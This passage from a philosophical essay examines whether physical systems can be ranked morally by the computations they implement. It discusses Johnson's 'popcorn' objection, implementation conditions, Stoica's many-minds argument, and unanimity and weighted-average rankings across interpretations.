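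Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, instead call such cases indeterminate, meaning that the system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it is actually computing. Someone who wants to rank the device has several computations to evaluate on Chalmers's view, whereas on Copeland and Shagrir's view nothing about the device settles which one to evaluate.

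### Levels and boundaries

If a laptop emulates a person whose hand is on a hot stove, its gates perform vast numbers of operations like AND, its program updates the states of the emulated neurons, and the emulated person tries to get away from something painful. All three descriptions are true of the same run.

Tasomik suggests we should often look for general tasks directly. When a rabbit runs from a predator, it is easier to recognise escape behaviour than to work out a formal description of the rabbit's brain and infer the escape from that. We also have stronger feelings about how much escape or learning matters than about how much a single transition in an automaton matters.

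General descriptions can fit too many things. Tomasik defines reinforcement, for the sake of argument, as doing something and then continuing to do it to a greater degree. A falling ball meets this definition because it keeps falling, and faster, but few people would conclude that gravity rewards it. A more detailed definition would exclude the ball, but someone has to decide which details matter.

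Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that anyone who attributes an algorithm to a physical system makes three choices that physics doesn't dictate:

- environment delineation: where the system ends and its surroundings begin;
- mechanism designation: which of its features count as inputs and outputs;
- meaning assignment: what the states of those features stand for.

Relabelling and regrouping both belong to meaning assignment. Percy illustrates mechanism designation with a device that has two inputs and two outputs. The first output alone computes XOR, the second alone computes AND, and together they add two binary digits, with the second output as the carry. Similarly, a grandfather clock's minute hand points straight up 12 times in half a day, but its two hands overlap only 11 times, so the clock divides the half-day into either 12 or 11 equal parts, depending on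 which event is counted.

XOR and AND are both parts of what the adding device does, so these examples are less troubling than they look. Someone who ignores one output is describing part of the device, not a rival computation. In principle, a ranking could avoid choosing between outputs by considering every input and output together.

We would still have to decide where the device ends. Percy imagines a blind user who types a sum into a laptop. A robot reads the sum from the screen, works it out and speaks the answer. The laptop and the robot each run an algorithm, but the user relies on the algorithm they run together. We can't treat them as separate devices just because electricity changes to light at the screen, since a laptop may itself contain parts that work by magnetism or light.

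According to Percy, these choices push computational theories of consciousness to weaken one of three claims: that the computation has effects, that it can run on any suitable material, or that only a modest share of physical systems are conscious. But Percy doesn't think the theories are beyond rescue. A billion grains of sand can form an enormous number of patterns, but each grain can fall to the ground only once, so it is hard to see how they could work as a long chain of logic gates. The causal structure that a mind needs may likewise be rare, even in vast physical systems.

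### Which differences matter morally

Suppose that V depends only on the pattern of a computation's transitions. Let R be a computation's rule, and let h be a one-to-one renaming of its states. The renamed computation follows a rule R′ such that

R′(h(s)) = h(R(s)).

Renaming a state and then applying the new rule leads to the same state as applying the old rule and then renaming the result. The two computations have the same pattern, so V gives them the same value. We call this kind of V structural.

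Relabelling a device's voltages doesn't change a structural V. If the laptop's engineers rewrote their manual so that high voltages meant 0, every AND gate in the laptop would become an OR gate. But each voltage would still cause the same later voltages, and the emulated person would be no better or worse off.

*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) discusses the same fact as a difficulty for theories of computation. It explains that AND and OR mirror each other, so structure alone can't establish which of them a gate computes. This is a problem for a theory that is supposed to tell us what the gate computes, but a structural V doesn't require an answer to that question.

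Some people will not want V to be structural. They may think that grief is bad partly because it is about a loved one's death. If they are right, a state's value depends on what it represents as well as what it does, so relabelling could change that value.

Regrouping the voltage ranges can change the result even for a structural V. XOR gives 1 for two of the four possible input pairs and 0 for the other two, while OR gives 1 for three and 0 for one. Renaming can't turn an even split into an uneven one, so the device with 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 volts has two different patterns, and V could give them different values.

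Shagrir's cell is a subtler case because AND and OR have the same pattern. A structural V would treat the two rules alike but might still distinguish between particular runs. For example, if one input is low and the other is in the middle range, the inputs count as two equal digits under AND but two different digits under OR.

Describing the device at a different level can also change the pattern. V might assign a value near zero to a single AND operation and −400 to the program the gates are running. These values don't conflict the way two values for the same program would, but someone still has to decide which level to evaluate.

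### Hemmo and Shenker's theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, trace this ambiguity to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the exact states of systems to their large-scale properties. They call a property such as volume or voltage a macrovariable because it only partly describes a system's exact state. A state has many macrovariables at once, and each changes as the state changes.

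On their account, a computation is a system's dynamics plus a choice of macrovariables to label as 0 and 1. Their multiple-computations theorem, a modest version of Putnam's result, is that even fairly simple systems can perform more than one computation at once, whichever of the usual conditions we place on implementation. They consider this uncontroversial, and the gates above support their view.

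They then apply the theorem to brains. If a mind is a computation and a brain performs several, the brain seems to have several minds. Each would be a whole mind belonging to the whole brain, not a separate process in one part of it.

The theorem alone doesn't prove that a brain has two minds. A cell can compute both AND and OR without having a mind. To prove it, one would have to find two computations in the brain that are both of the right kind to be minds. Someone who believes that only rare and intricate patterns are minds can accept the theorem and deny that any brain contains two.

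Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's surroundings don't settle which computation it performs, because the surroundings also have many macrovariables. A laptop's screen responds to some of the laptop's voltages and not to its other properties, which may seem to single out one computation. But a measuring device might interact with the laptop electrically through one pair of macrovariables and gravitationally through another, and each interaction depends on a different property of the laptop. To prioritize the electrical interaction, we would need a reason to prefer the device's electrical properties to its gravitational ones. Using a second device to decide would raise the same question about that device.

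One possible objection is that muscles determine which computation a brain runs, because they contract in response to particular electrical signals. Hemmo and Shenker reply that this assumes only contractions count as behaviour. They also repeat Putnam's argument that functionalism would then become behaviourism. But that argument relies on the simple mapping account, which they adopt as a working hypothesis, and it fails under Chalmers's stricter conditions.

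They propose an identity theory, in which one of the brain's macrovariables is identical to the person's experience, so no further device has to select it. This ends the regress but, as they acknowledge, rules out multiple realisation. An emulated person would then feel pain only if the computer shared the relevant physical property with a brain.

A functionalist could similarly end the regress by claiming that an experience is a certain pattern of causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. Hemmo and Shenker would object that if all the realisations of pain have no physical property in common, they must have something non-physical in common. This objection seems hasty, because a pattern of causes in a laptop is a physical fact about the laptop, even if a brain can have the same pattern.

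### Content, use and surroundings

Shagrir thinks content determines which computation a system performs. He supposes that his imaginary cell helps an animal recognise brown cows. One input is above 50 millivolts only when the animal sees something brown, the other only when it sees a cow, and the output only when it sees a brown cow. AND explains how the cell does this, because brown cows are the things that are both brown and cows. OR fits the cell's voltages just as well but doesn't explain how the animal recognises brown cows. A cell that detected black dogs in the same way would also compute AND, since Shagrir counts only the mathematical side of the content.

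Shagrir gives a more recent example in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, where the same gate is connected to a robot arm in two ways. In one arrangement, the arm moves if either of two sensors detects pressure, and OR explains the movement. In the other, the arm moves only if both sensors detect pressure, and AND explains it. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate must determine what it computes, and suggests that this factor is what the voltages represent.

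Frances Egan disagrees in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. The sensors send high voltages in one arrangement and low voltages in the other, which is a causal difference. Egan argues that once we have specified how the gate behaves at each voltage, we don't need content to determine anything more about its computation.

Egan's reply works well for a structural V, which can evaluate the gate's full pattern of responses without choosing between AND and OR. It helps less with regrouping. The full pattern of Shagrir's cell is a table with three values, and we could insist that the cell computes this table rather than AND or OR. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst give an answer of this kind. But a real neuron's voltage varies continuously, so if we always choose the most detailed description, we end up describing the neuron's complete physics, which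 no emulation shares.

Pragmatists hold that the scientist's explanatory aims determine which computation a system performs, while Piccinini holds that it depends on how the system interacts with its immediate environment. Percy objects that if an observer's perspective determined which computation a brain performed, one person could change whether another was conscious just by viewing them differently.

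If surroundings help determine which computation a brain runs, as externalism says they help determine meaning, then identical brains could differ in moral value. Yet if a surgeon could reconnect the nerves of a person in agony to a different arm without changing anything in the brain for the next minute, hardly anyone would expect the agony to become milder.

### Stoica's argument from many minds

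Stoica believes that if minds were computations, each brain would have a huge number of contradictory minds. He starts with a computer that keeps its input in memory and has a clock, so that it never returns to an earlier state. Different inputs then take it through separate sequences of states, which we can treat as equally long. If we swap the labels of two sequences, state by state, each state still leads to the one that the program lists next. Stoica proves that we can therefore reinterpret the run for any input as the run for any other.

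He illustrates this with a program about two friends who want to share six coins fairly: three worth 5 cents, two worth 10 and one worth 25. There are 64 ways to divide them. The program checks only the division in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then reinterprets the computer's final state as the result for another division. If the first friend gives away coins worth m cents, the difference becomes

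60 − 2m.

Giving away the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin makes m = 30, so the difference is 0 and the division is fair. Stoica thinks the computer performed this second calculation too, in encrypted form.

One could object that the reinterpretation does the computing, since someone has to subtract 2m to get the answer. Stoica anticipates a version of this objection. He concedes that the reinterpretation is equivalent to undoing the calculation and redoing it for another division, but replies that we can apply it in a single step. He also admits that extracting each of the 64 results would take a separate reinterpretation, so the program offers no shortcut.

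Stoica next imagines that the computer runs an AI that comments on the result. After getting 7, for example, it might write that seven reminds it of Snow White. Under another interpretation of the same run, the AI gets a different number and writes something else. Stoica concludes that no fact determines which number the AI is thinking of. He extends the theorem to brains, because they store memories and change irreversibly. So either every brain has many contradictory minds or minds are not computations.

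To decide between these options, Stoica asks readers to consider their own minds. Far more interpretations of a brain would describe incoherent minds than coherent ones. If all these minds existed, a reader would almost certainly have an incoherent one. Since readers find their minds fairly coherent, Stoica infers that the other minds don't exist and that minds are not computations. This argument assumes that every interpretation is equally likely to be someone's mind. Functionalists who give less weight to contorted interpretations will deny that assumption.

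A structural V has a deeper problem if we describe each track only as a series of whole states. All the tracks then have the same pattern, one distinct state after another. If minds depend only on that pattern, swapping the tracks' names can't produce a different mind. But such a V would be useless, because it would give a cat's nap and an hour of torture the same value if they took the same number of steps.

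To tell them apart, V has to consider the machine's parts and how they affect one another. Stoica's reinterpretation doesn't preserve the parts. In the coin example, what the cells that store the difference mean now also depends on the cells that store the division. Chalmers requires a separate region for each component of a computation, so this reinterpretation doesn't count as an implementation.

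Stoica replies that if implementation depended on internal structure, there could be no universal computers, because a universal Turing machine can simulate machines that have more symbols or internal states than it has. This isn't decisive against Chalmers, because he requires only separate regions, not a part-for-part match between the two machines. A region can contain many squares of tape, so a universal machine can use a block of its squares for each square of the machine it simulates. Computers that move data around in memory are still a difficulty for Chalmers, but they don't make every scrambled reading as good as the ordinary one.

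### Whether a signal is a reward or a punishment

The most worrying relabelling for a moral ranking would turn pleasure into pain. Tomasik mentions a hypothesis that brief bursts of dopamine signal that an outcome was better than expected, while bursts of serotonin signal that it was worse. He adds that the two chemicals' roles could just as easily have been reversed.

His essay on Reducing Suffering suggests that later behaviour can show what a signal means. An artificial agent takes an action three times, receives the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. It then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000 and avoids the action from then on. The table gives three ways to read these signals. Two's complement and sign-and-magnitude are standard ways for computers to store negative numbers.

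| Signal | Unsigned | Two's complement | Sign and magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0110 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0111 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1111 | 15 | −1 | −7 |
| 1011 | 11 | −5 | −3 |
| 1000 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

If the signals are read as unsigned numbers, the agent gave up an action just after receiving its largest rewards. That is possible, but it needs a more complicated explanation, so Tomasik infers that signals beginning with 1 are probably negative.

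This inference doesn't depend on what we call the actions, because renaming them consistently doesn't change whether an agent repeats its last action or switches. So if a reward is a signal that makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did, a structural V can distinguish rewards from punishments.

Regrouping could still reverse the sign. Suppose the agent takes action A for six trials and then switches to B. If we define a new action, X, as "A in the first six trials or B after that", the agent seems to have continued with X, as though the last three signals had rewarded it. But if those signals had also begun with 0, the agent would have kept doing A after the sixth trial, and so would have stopped doing X. The same kind of signal that encouraged X in the earlier trials would then have discouraged it. This description works only if we accept a rule that changes after the sixth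 trial.

We may be able to infer a number's sign from the agent's behaviour but not its size. In two's complement the three punishments get worse, from −1 to −8, but in sign-and-magnitude they get milder, from −7 to 0. Both readings fit what the agent did. We might learn more by offering it choices between actions that lead to different punishments. But even if it consistently preferred 1111 to 1000, we would learn only their order, which isn't enough for the sums Tomasik wants to do.

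An emulated agent might also be deleted before it could avoid anything. Its punishment would then have no effect on later behaviour, though it would presumably have been just as bad. For V to have the right sign, it would have to depend on how the signal was already changing the agent, or on what the agent would have done next.

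## Whether a ranking contradicts itself when interpretations differ

A device with three voltage ranges can compute XOR under one grouping of those ranges and OR under another, and a value function may give the two computations different values. Johnson thinks this kind of ambiguity ruins any attempt to rank physical systems by the computations they perform. In the online exchange with Jessica Taylor, he added that incompatible interpretations would let us prove any physical system superior to any other.

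### Johnson's argument, premise by premise

Johnson never sets out the argument formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. No fact settles which computation a physical system performs.
2. Moral value attaches to computations, so a system has whatever value its computation has.
3. For any two systems A and B, some interpretation makes A better than B, and another makes B better than A.
4. Whatever is true under some interpretation is true.
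5. So A is better than B, and B is better than A.
6. This holds for every pair of systems, so finding out which computations matter most is "provably impossible".

Johnson states the first two premises and the conclusions. He leaves the third and fourth largely implicit, but the conclusions don't follow without them.

The claim that no fact settles which computation a system performs could mean that the facts rule out no interpretation. This strong reading is false even for the device that cycles through four states, since twelve of the fifteen ways to group its states don't fit its behaviour. The weak reading is that the facts fit more than one interpretation, and a gate that computes both AND and OR is good evidence for that.

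Johnson needs the strong reading to reverse every comparison. If only three interpretations fit a pair of devices, and A ranks above B on all three, nobody can show that B is better. A commenter made much the same point under *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017), the forum version of Johnson's post. (Tomasik co-founded the institute, which studied how to reduce suffering.) The commenter claimed that most physical processes have very few reasonable interpretations, not that each has exactly one. Johnson replied that many people had tried and failed to make this precise, and that it might be impossible.

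Another participant quoted a paper that counts the automata a system can realise once it must meet counterfactual conditions. These conditions rule out all but a vanishingly small fraction, though the number that remain still grows exponentially. Johnson called the approach useful but doubted that it would work for quantum systems or for brains, with their messy levels of abstraction. These are fair doubts about whether anyone has found the right test, but they don't show that every interpretation passes.

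Johnson himself would give up the premise that value attaches to computations. He prefers to define value in physical terms, and *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (Johnson 2024) again argues that atoms are a sturdier basis for consciousness than bits. Functionalists accept the premise, but Johnson's conclusion doesn't follow from it. If V assigns −400 to an hour of torture and +1 to a cat's nap, the torture is the worse computation, even if nobody can tell which of them a bag of popcorn performs. Johnson's argument therefore threatens the application of a ranking to physical systems, but not the ranking of computations as abstract types.

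Johnson could reply that we can fill in V only by starting from physical systems. Tomasik starts with a person in pain and a person on a lazy afternoon, and asks what makes the difference. Suppose the two brains differ both in which neurons fire and in their detailed chemistry. Under one interpretation, the computation covers only the firing, and under another it also includes the chemistry. We can tell from the comparison that something in the first brain is worse, but not which of the two computations should get the low value. This hardly matters for humans, because the firing and the chemistry occur together, but it matters a great deal for a digital emulation that reproduces only the firing.

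So ambiguity makes it harder to choose V as well as to apply it. But this shortage of evidence does not prove impossibility. Taylor told Johnson that it is hard to prove a negative, and that Chalmers's conditions and better theories of counterfactuals might still offer ways to pick out computations.

### Two systems and two interpretations

Suppose that A and B are computers, and that two ways of reading their memories both pass whatever tests we set for implementation.

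| | Value of A | Value of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Interpretation 2 | −5 | 3 | −8 |

"A is better than B under interpretation 1" does not contradict "B is better than A under interpretation 2", just as a church can be left of an oak when seen from the road and right of it when seen from the river. Johnson gets a contradiction only by dropping the references to the interpretations. If he had one, he really could prove anything, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

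To drop the qualifier "under this interpretation", Johnson needs the premise that whatever is true under some interpretation is true, and a functionalist has little reason to grant it. If no interpretation has priority, as Johnson believes, then we have no basis for saying without qualification that A is better.

Some functionalists might insist that A performs both computations. They then have to give up the idea that a system has the value of the single computation it performs, and say what a system that performs two is worth. If they add the values, A and B are worth 5 each, which may be strange but is consistent.

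The simplest response to the table is to rank the systems only under a named interpretation and never say which is better overall. This is consistent, but it doesn't help a rescuer who can save only one of the two computers from a fire. If A ranks higher under interpretation 1 and B ranks higher under interpretation 2, the rescuer still doesn't know which to save.

Another response is to average. If interpretation 1 gets weight w and interpretation 2 gets the rest, the difference between A and B is

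8w − 8(1 − w) = 16w − 8.

With equal weights, the two systems tie at 2.5. If w is 0.6, A is worth 4 and B only 2.4, and if w is 0.4, B is worth more by the same margin. The average always gives the rescuer an answer, but in this example the answer depends on the weights chosen.

Physics suggests a way to avoid weights. Johnson told Taylor that a moral theory needs a "frame-invariant" way to identify computations. In special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about which of two distant events came first, but they all agree whenever one event could have influenced the other. Physicists can therefore still order events in a way that doesn't depend on the observer, though some pairs of events are left unordered.

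### Where all interpretations agree

We can rank physical systems in the same way. Call an interpretation admissible if it passes our tests for implementation. Then A is better than B if

V(c(A, i)) > V(c(B, i)) for every admissible interpretation i.

A ranking by unanimity places A above B only if A is better under every interpretation. It can't contradict itself, because B then isn't better than A under any interpretation. It also can't place A above B, B above C, and C above A. But it may leave many pairs unranked, and how many depends on which interpretations we admit.

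This example assigns invented values to a computer that emulates a person burning alive, a computer that emulates a sleepy cat, and a bag of popcorn.

| Interpretation | Burning person | Sleepy cat | Popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fine-grained | −400 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, coarser | −350 | −1 | 0 |
| Labels copied from other programs | 1 | −400 | −400 |

If we allow only the two ordinary interpretations, the burning person is worse than both the cat and the popcorn. The cat and the popcorn remain unranked because the cat's value is above zero on one interpretation and below zero on the other. If we also allow the copied labels, the burning person is best on one interpretation, so we can't rank any pair.

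Putnam's method provides a row like the last one for any systems that keep changing. If every mapping is allowed, requiring unanimity therefore leaves almost all systems unranked. The exceptions are systems with too few distinct states to match the programs at the top and bottom of V's scale. Allowing more interpretations can only remove rankings between systems, so a stricter test for implementation makes the ranking more complete. Johnson and the functionalists then disagree about how many interpretations pass this test, and the conditions proposed by Chalmers and others are directly relevant to that question.

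Unanimity can also settle some questions about how much worse one case is than another. On the two ordinary readings, the burning person is worse than the cat by at least 349 and at most 401. Suppose both readings put a minute of mild discomfort at −1. Preventing the burning then does more good than preventing 300 such minutes and less good than preventing 500. The readings disagree about 375 minutes, so there is no verdict. Someone who wants to add up suffering across many beings, as Tomasik does, could answer a fair number of questions with ranges like these, if the ranges stay narrow.

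The ranking also depends on whether we must interpret both systems in the same way. Suppose C is worth 10 and D is worth 8 under one interpretation, and they are worth 3 and 1 under another. C ranks higher under both. But if we may use the second interpretation for C and the first for D, C is worth 3 and D is worth 8, so the ranking reverses. We can forbid mixing interpretations when the systems are two laptops of the same design. It is harder to forbid when we compare a laptop with a brain, because no single scheme covers both voltages and neurons. This is a problem for functionalists in particular, because they most want to make such comparisons.

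Economists face a similar problem when they compare the welfare of different people. In 1970 Amartya Sen imagined a debate about whether the burning of Rome lowered the Romans' total welfare, given that Nero enjoyed it. If nobody can compare Nero's joy with anyone else's misery, the question has no answer. But we may be able to give a rough range for how much weight his joy should get relative to their misery, and the total may have fallen at every weight in that range. Sen showed that the ranking of outcomes becomes more complete as the range narrows. A ranking of physical systems works the same way, with interpretations in place of weights.

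Kit Fine's 1975 account of vagueness has the same structure. On this account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Applied to computers A and B, the account has the odd consequence that "One of them is better than the other" is true, because it is true under both interpretations, but neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is true.

A and B are not equally good either. Joseph Raz proposed testing for equality by improving one option slightly and seeing whether it becomes the better of the two. Let A+ be A improved by 1 under both interpretations, so that it is worth 11 and −4. A+ is still better than B under interpretation 1 and worse under interpretation 2. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, as it is when we average the interpretations with equal weights.

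Philosophers disagree about what to call such a pair. Raz considered the two items incomparable. Ruth Chang holds that they may be "on a par", which would be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome argues that "better" is vague here. Nobody in this debate thinks that such pairs stop us from ranking the rest.

An incomplete ranking creates a practical risk. Someone who has A+ may swap it for B, since neither is better, and then swap B for A for the same reason. They end up with A, which is worse than A+ under both interpretations, even though neither swap was a mistake. They can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up, but this requires keeping track of their past choices.

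In the comments on *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, Tomasik gives a realistic case of interpretations that agree on one comparison but not on another. One artificial agent stays in a room because it is enjoying a party. Another is cold and keeps moving towards the warmer parts of its room, but doesn't leave because it is even colder outside. We would say the first agent is doing well and the second badly. But rewards that are all positive, all negative or mixed can each reproduce both agents' behaviour.

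For example, if staying at the party is worth 5 and leaving is worth 2, we can subtract 10 from both, and the agent will still stay. Each agent is therefore better off inside than outside on every such reading, but whether the partygoer is better off than the shivering agent depends on the reading. Tomasik concludes that the sign must come from what humans know about parties and cold rooms, and he sees no principled way to assign one to a simple agent that merely behaves like the partygoer.

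### Complex standards and contrived tables

A critic can ask where the list of admissible interpretations comes from. In what one commenter considered the best form of the popcorn objection, we can exclude popcorn only by adding conditions on interpretations, and each condition makes the theory more arbitrary. The same commenter thought the added arbitrariness might matter little to people who already believe that human values are complicated, because V will contain far more arbitrary detail than the conditions do.

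Taylor argued similarly that since people already accept that no simple rule captures what humans value, they could also accept that no simple rule captures which physical systems run which programs. Taylor expected that we would never finish working out which computations we care about, but that with effort we would get better approximations. Taylor also argued that a standard can be consistent without being objective, and gave the example of the universal prior, a way of assigning probabilities that depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

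Johnson replied by comparing the problem to early nineteenth-century physics, when people had rules of thumb about electricity and magnetism but no theory that united them. Anyone content with the rules of thumb would not have found what Faraday found. This is a good reason to keep looking for a simpler theory of consciousness, but it doesn't show that the complicated standard is inconsistent. Johnson ended by telling Taylor that they agreed on the facts and differed only in their intuitions about what followed.

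Tomasik's essay on interpreting physical systems, published on Reducing Suffering, offers a more everyday defence. A sculptor can see a statue in an uncut block of marble, and we can likewise mentally carve a table out of any sufficiently big piece of matter. Nobody infers that tables can't be a matter of structure, or that every block of stone is as much a table as an ordinary table is. Some objects are more naturally tables than others, and those are the ones we call tables. Tomasik says the same of algorithms. He adds that identity theorists face the problem too, since with enough ingenuity we could carve firing C-fibres out of any chunk of matter unless we insist on particular chemicals in particular places.

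The analogy works well against the argument that a concept is useless if contrived readings can apply it everywhere. It also suggests that the contrived readings themselves are of no use, just as you can't put a plate on a table that is still inside a block of marble. Reading thirst in a working model of a dog's brain lets us predict that the dog will look for its water bowl, but reading the same thirst in the molecules of a wall doesn't help us predict where the molecules will go next.

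But disagreements about tables matter less than disagreements about minds. If picnickers eat off a flat rock, it doesn't matter whether they agree that it is a table. Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, asked Johnson why looseness that is harmless in the word "table" should be a problem in "suffering". Johnson replied that a loose word gets its meaning from the network of ordinary uses around it and loses that meaning when we use it elsewhere. The institute wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and even video game characters, which is very far from ordinary use. A commenter observed that the looseness of "table" would bother us too if we had serious disputes about borderline tables.

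This is a reasonable worry about new cases, but it is separate from the worry about contradiction. If it is unsettled whether a word applies to some new kind of program, the ranking has a gap there. It does not follow that the program is both better and worse than a human being in agony.

### Disagreements between functionalists

Johnson also argues that functionalism can't settle disputes about who suffers. For example, Tomasik believes that many animals suffer a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who, like Tomasik, holds that consciousness is computational, is confident that animals are not conscious, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson says that if there is no privileged definition of suffering, the two can only compare intuitions. He expects the problem to get worse with artificial minds and aliens, which may have no way to tell us how they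 feel.

Unlike the popcorn problem, which is about interpretations, this dispute is about V, so it would remain even if each system performed exactly one computation.

In another essay on the website Reducing Suffering, about whether consciousness poses a special "hard problem", Tomasik compares consciousness to justice. People mean different things by "justice", but once we fix a definition, how just a particular society is becomes a question of fact. Similarly, if we decide that suffering requires a brain to model its own painful signals, biologists can investigate whether insect brains do that. People who disagree would benefit greatly from first working out whether they are arguing about the facts or the definition.

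Two commenters on *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* offered further defenses of functionalism. One said that no theory of mind settles such disputes by itself, and that at least 70% of the work is empirical research. Another argued that a precise enough account of the functional role of suffering would give objective criteria for it. Johnson answered that suffering must have a crisp, objective existence before anyone can explain its role precisely. This requirement seems too strict, because people explain the functions of markets and immune systems without a crisp boundary for either.

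Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) shows most clearly how two functionalists can differ. Tomasik spoke to Luke Muehlhauser, who was then investigating for the grantmaker which beings deserve moral concern. They agreed that consciousness is physical and functional, that it varies along many dimensions, and that it probably has no sharp boundary, just as none separates face-recognition software from other programs.

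Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagreed about systems that are far from typical examples of consciousness. Muehlhauser thought a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all. Tomasik thought everything fits every concept to some degree. A human might fit "conscious" at 99% and an electron at 0.01%, just as a turtle might fit "mammal" at 0.1%.

Muehlhauser objected that nobody uses other concepts like this. Someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs just because the two are a finite distance apart in the space of concepts. He called the result "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik returned to his point about agents that maximise a total. If an agent that maximised tables had to choose between one ordinary table and an enormous number of electrons, it would need to know whether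 an electron is a table to some tiny degree or not at all.

Even a tiny moral weight, unlike a weight of zero, can dominate a sum if enough things have it. The universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons, so if each had 10⁻⁶⁰ of a human's moral weight, together they would count for as much as 10²⁰ people. Tomasik doesn't estimate the weight. He says he finds it unappealing for fundamental physics to dominate his concerns, and in practice he compromises between several theories, as if each had delegates in a parliament.

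Tomasik and Muehlhauser might have similar practical views despite this dispute. If Tomasik gave steeply less value to simpler systems, and rounded very small values down to zero, his priorities could be much the same as Muehlhauser's. Some of Tomasik's colleagues at the institute were also sceptical of his reluctance to draw hard boundaries. Functionalism allows such a boundary, although Tomasik thinks its exact position would be arbitrary.

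Tomasik and Muehlhauser also differ on insects. Tomasik suggested that the number of neurons, or its square root, might serve as a rough guide to an animal's degree of consciousness. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a bee would count for 1/86,000 of a person by neuron count and about 1/290 by its square root. The human counts for more on both measures, but the ratios differ almost 300-fold. Muehlhauser wouldn't rely on either measure without knowing what an insect's neurons do, for the same reason that he wouldn't care about a giant lookup table even if it used more steps than a human brain.

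### Whether agreement needs a common truth

When Johnson asked what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, Tomasik answered that a definition should fit our feelings of empathy, our principles against discrimination and what we learn from cognitive science. Tomasik hopes that views will converge as neuroscientists learn more. Johnson thinks this hope concedes that there is an objective truth about consciousness, because views can't converge without one.

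People can come to agree about suffering even if "suffering" doesn't name a precise natural category, because they have similar brains and have learned the same facts. For example, most people who see how an animal reacts to injury feel some sympathy for it. But this agreement might not extend to aliens with different emotions, or even to every pair of well-informed people.

Muehlhauser and Tomasik discussed a test in which both would agree in advance on some way of improving their judgement, such as learning many more true facts, and then observe which way their intuitions moved. They thought that if one of them moved towards the other, this would be a small amount of evidence, because the result might reflect only how two particular people respond to facts.

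Johnson also contrasts consciousness with the vital force that biologists once thought living things contained. Biologists later replaced the vital force with a set of processes they understood better. When Tomasik and Muehlhauser tried to break consciousness down in the same way, they became less certain about moral value, as Johnson would expect if consciousness were a real thing and they were wrong to break it down. This is some evidence for his view, but people also become less certain when they learn that a subject is more complicated than they thought.

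Even an objective truth about consciousness might not give Johnson the clear boundaries he wants. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2016 that if there are objective moral facts, moral vagueness lies in the world and not merely in our language. If she is right, there could still be no definite answer for some creatures, even if realism about suffering is true.

### A subjective definition and an urgent duty

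Johnson's most serious objection is practical. He finds three themes in the institute's work: suffering is what is bad, it is critically important to eliminate what is bad, and each of us must define suffering for ourselves. He thinks any two of these are acceptable together, but all three could justify anything.

Johnson spells "suffering" backwards and imagines a group that calls "gnireffus" the worst thing in the cosmos and considers minimising it a moral imperative. The group also says that what counts as gnireffus is subjective, and that nobody can objectively tell whether a physical system contains any. We would be right to worry about what such a group might do. Johnson thinks we are more trusting of people who talk about suffering because we assume the word refers to something real.

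Comparing suffering to gnireffus is unfair in one way, because nobody knows what gnireffus is, whereas everyone knows clear cases of suffering. A definition of "suffering" that left out a person burning alive would be a bad one, even if no fact about the universe made it false. So Tomasik's freedom to choose a definition applies mostly to unclear cases.

Unclear cases can matter most to someone who adds everything up. A person who gives each electron a tiny weight might conclude that the suffering of all humans and animals is negligible compared with the electrons' total, and act on that conclusion. They would then bring the urgency of the clear cases to whatever they had decided about the unclear ones. Johnson also worries that an organisation could keep the aim of reducing suffering while its members' idea of suffering slowly changed, until it was pursuing something quite different under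 the same name.

An objective definition wouldn't remove the danger, because people who are sure they have found the true theory of suffering can be just as reckless, perhaps more so if they see no reason to compromise. Johnson himself says it would be unfair to single out the institute, and that its members have been thoughtful and cooperative.

Tomasik doesn't think admitting that his concern is arbitrary should weaken it. Knowing that ice cream is only a particular arrangement of atoms doesn't make it taste worse. If physicists discovered a particle that was present whenever anyone was in pain, we would still have to choose to care about it, and he thinks that choice would be no less arbitrary than caring about certain movements of ordinary matter. This is a good answer to someone who asks why he cares at all, but it doesn't answer Johnson, who wants to know what would stop a person from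 caring about the wrong thing on an enormous scale.

Requiring unanimity would prevent many of the worst cases. Someone following this rule would take drastic action only when every reasonable definition of suffering, and every admissible interpretation of the systems involved, leads to the same conclusion. They could still rescue people from fires, but they couldn't sacrifice those people to benefit electrons. However, the rule would give little protection to beings whose status is disputed. If insects do suffer, people who wait for Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Tomasik to agree could ignore a vast number of them indefinitely.

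## Weighting every interpretation of a physical system

Unanimity leaves two systems unranked whenever admissible interpretations disagree about them. Tomasik's essay on the Reducing Suffering website proposes a rule meant to give every system a number. It uses all possible interpretations at once and gives the more plausible ones more weight:

value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c)

The sum runs over every interpretation i of the physical system p, and c is short for the computation c(p, i). Each system's weights add up to 1, so its value is a weighted average of the values of all the computations someone could interpret it as performing.

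Suppose a computer emulates a sleepy cat. An ordinary interpretation gives it a value of +1, a coarser one gives −1, and one with labels copied from a torture program gives −400. With weights of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the computer is worth

0.6 − 0.399 − 0.4 = −0.199.

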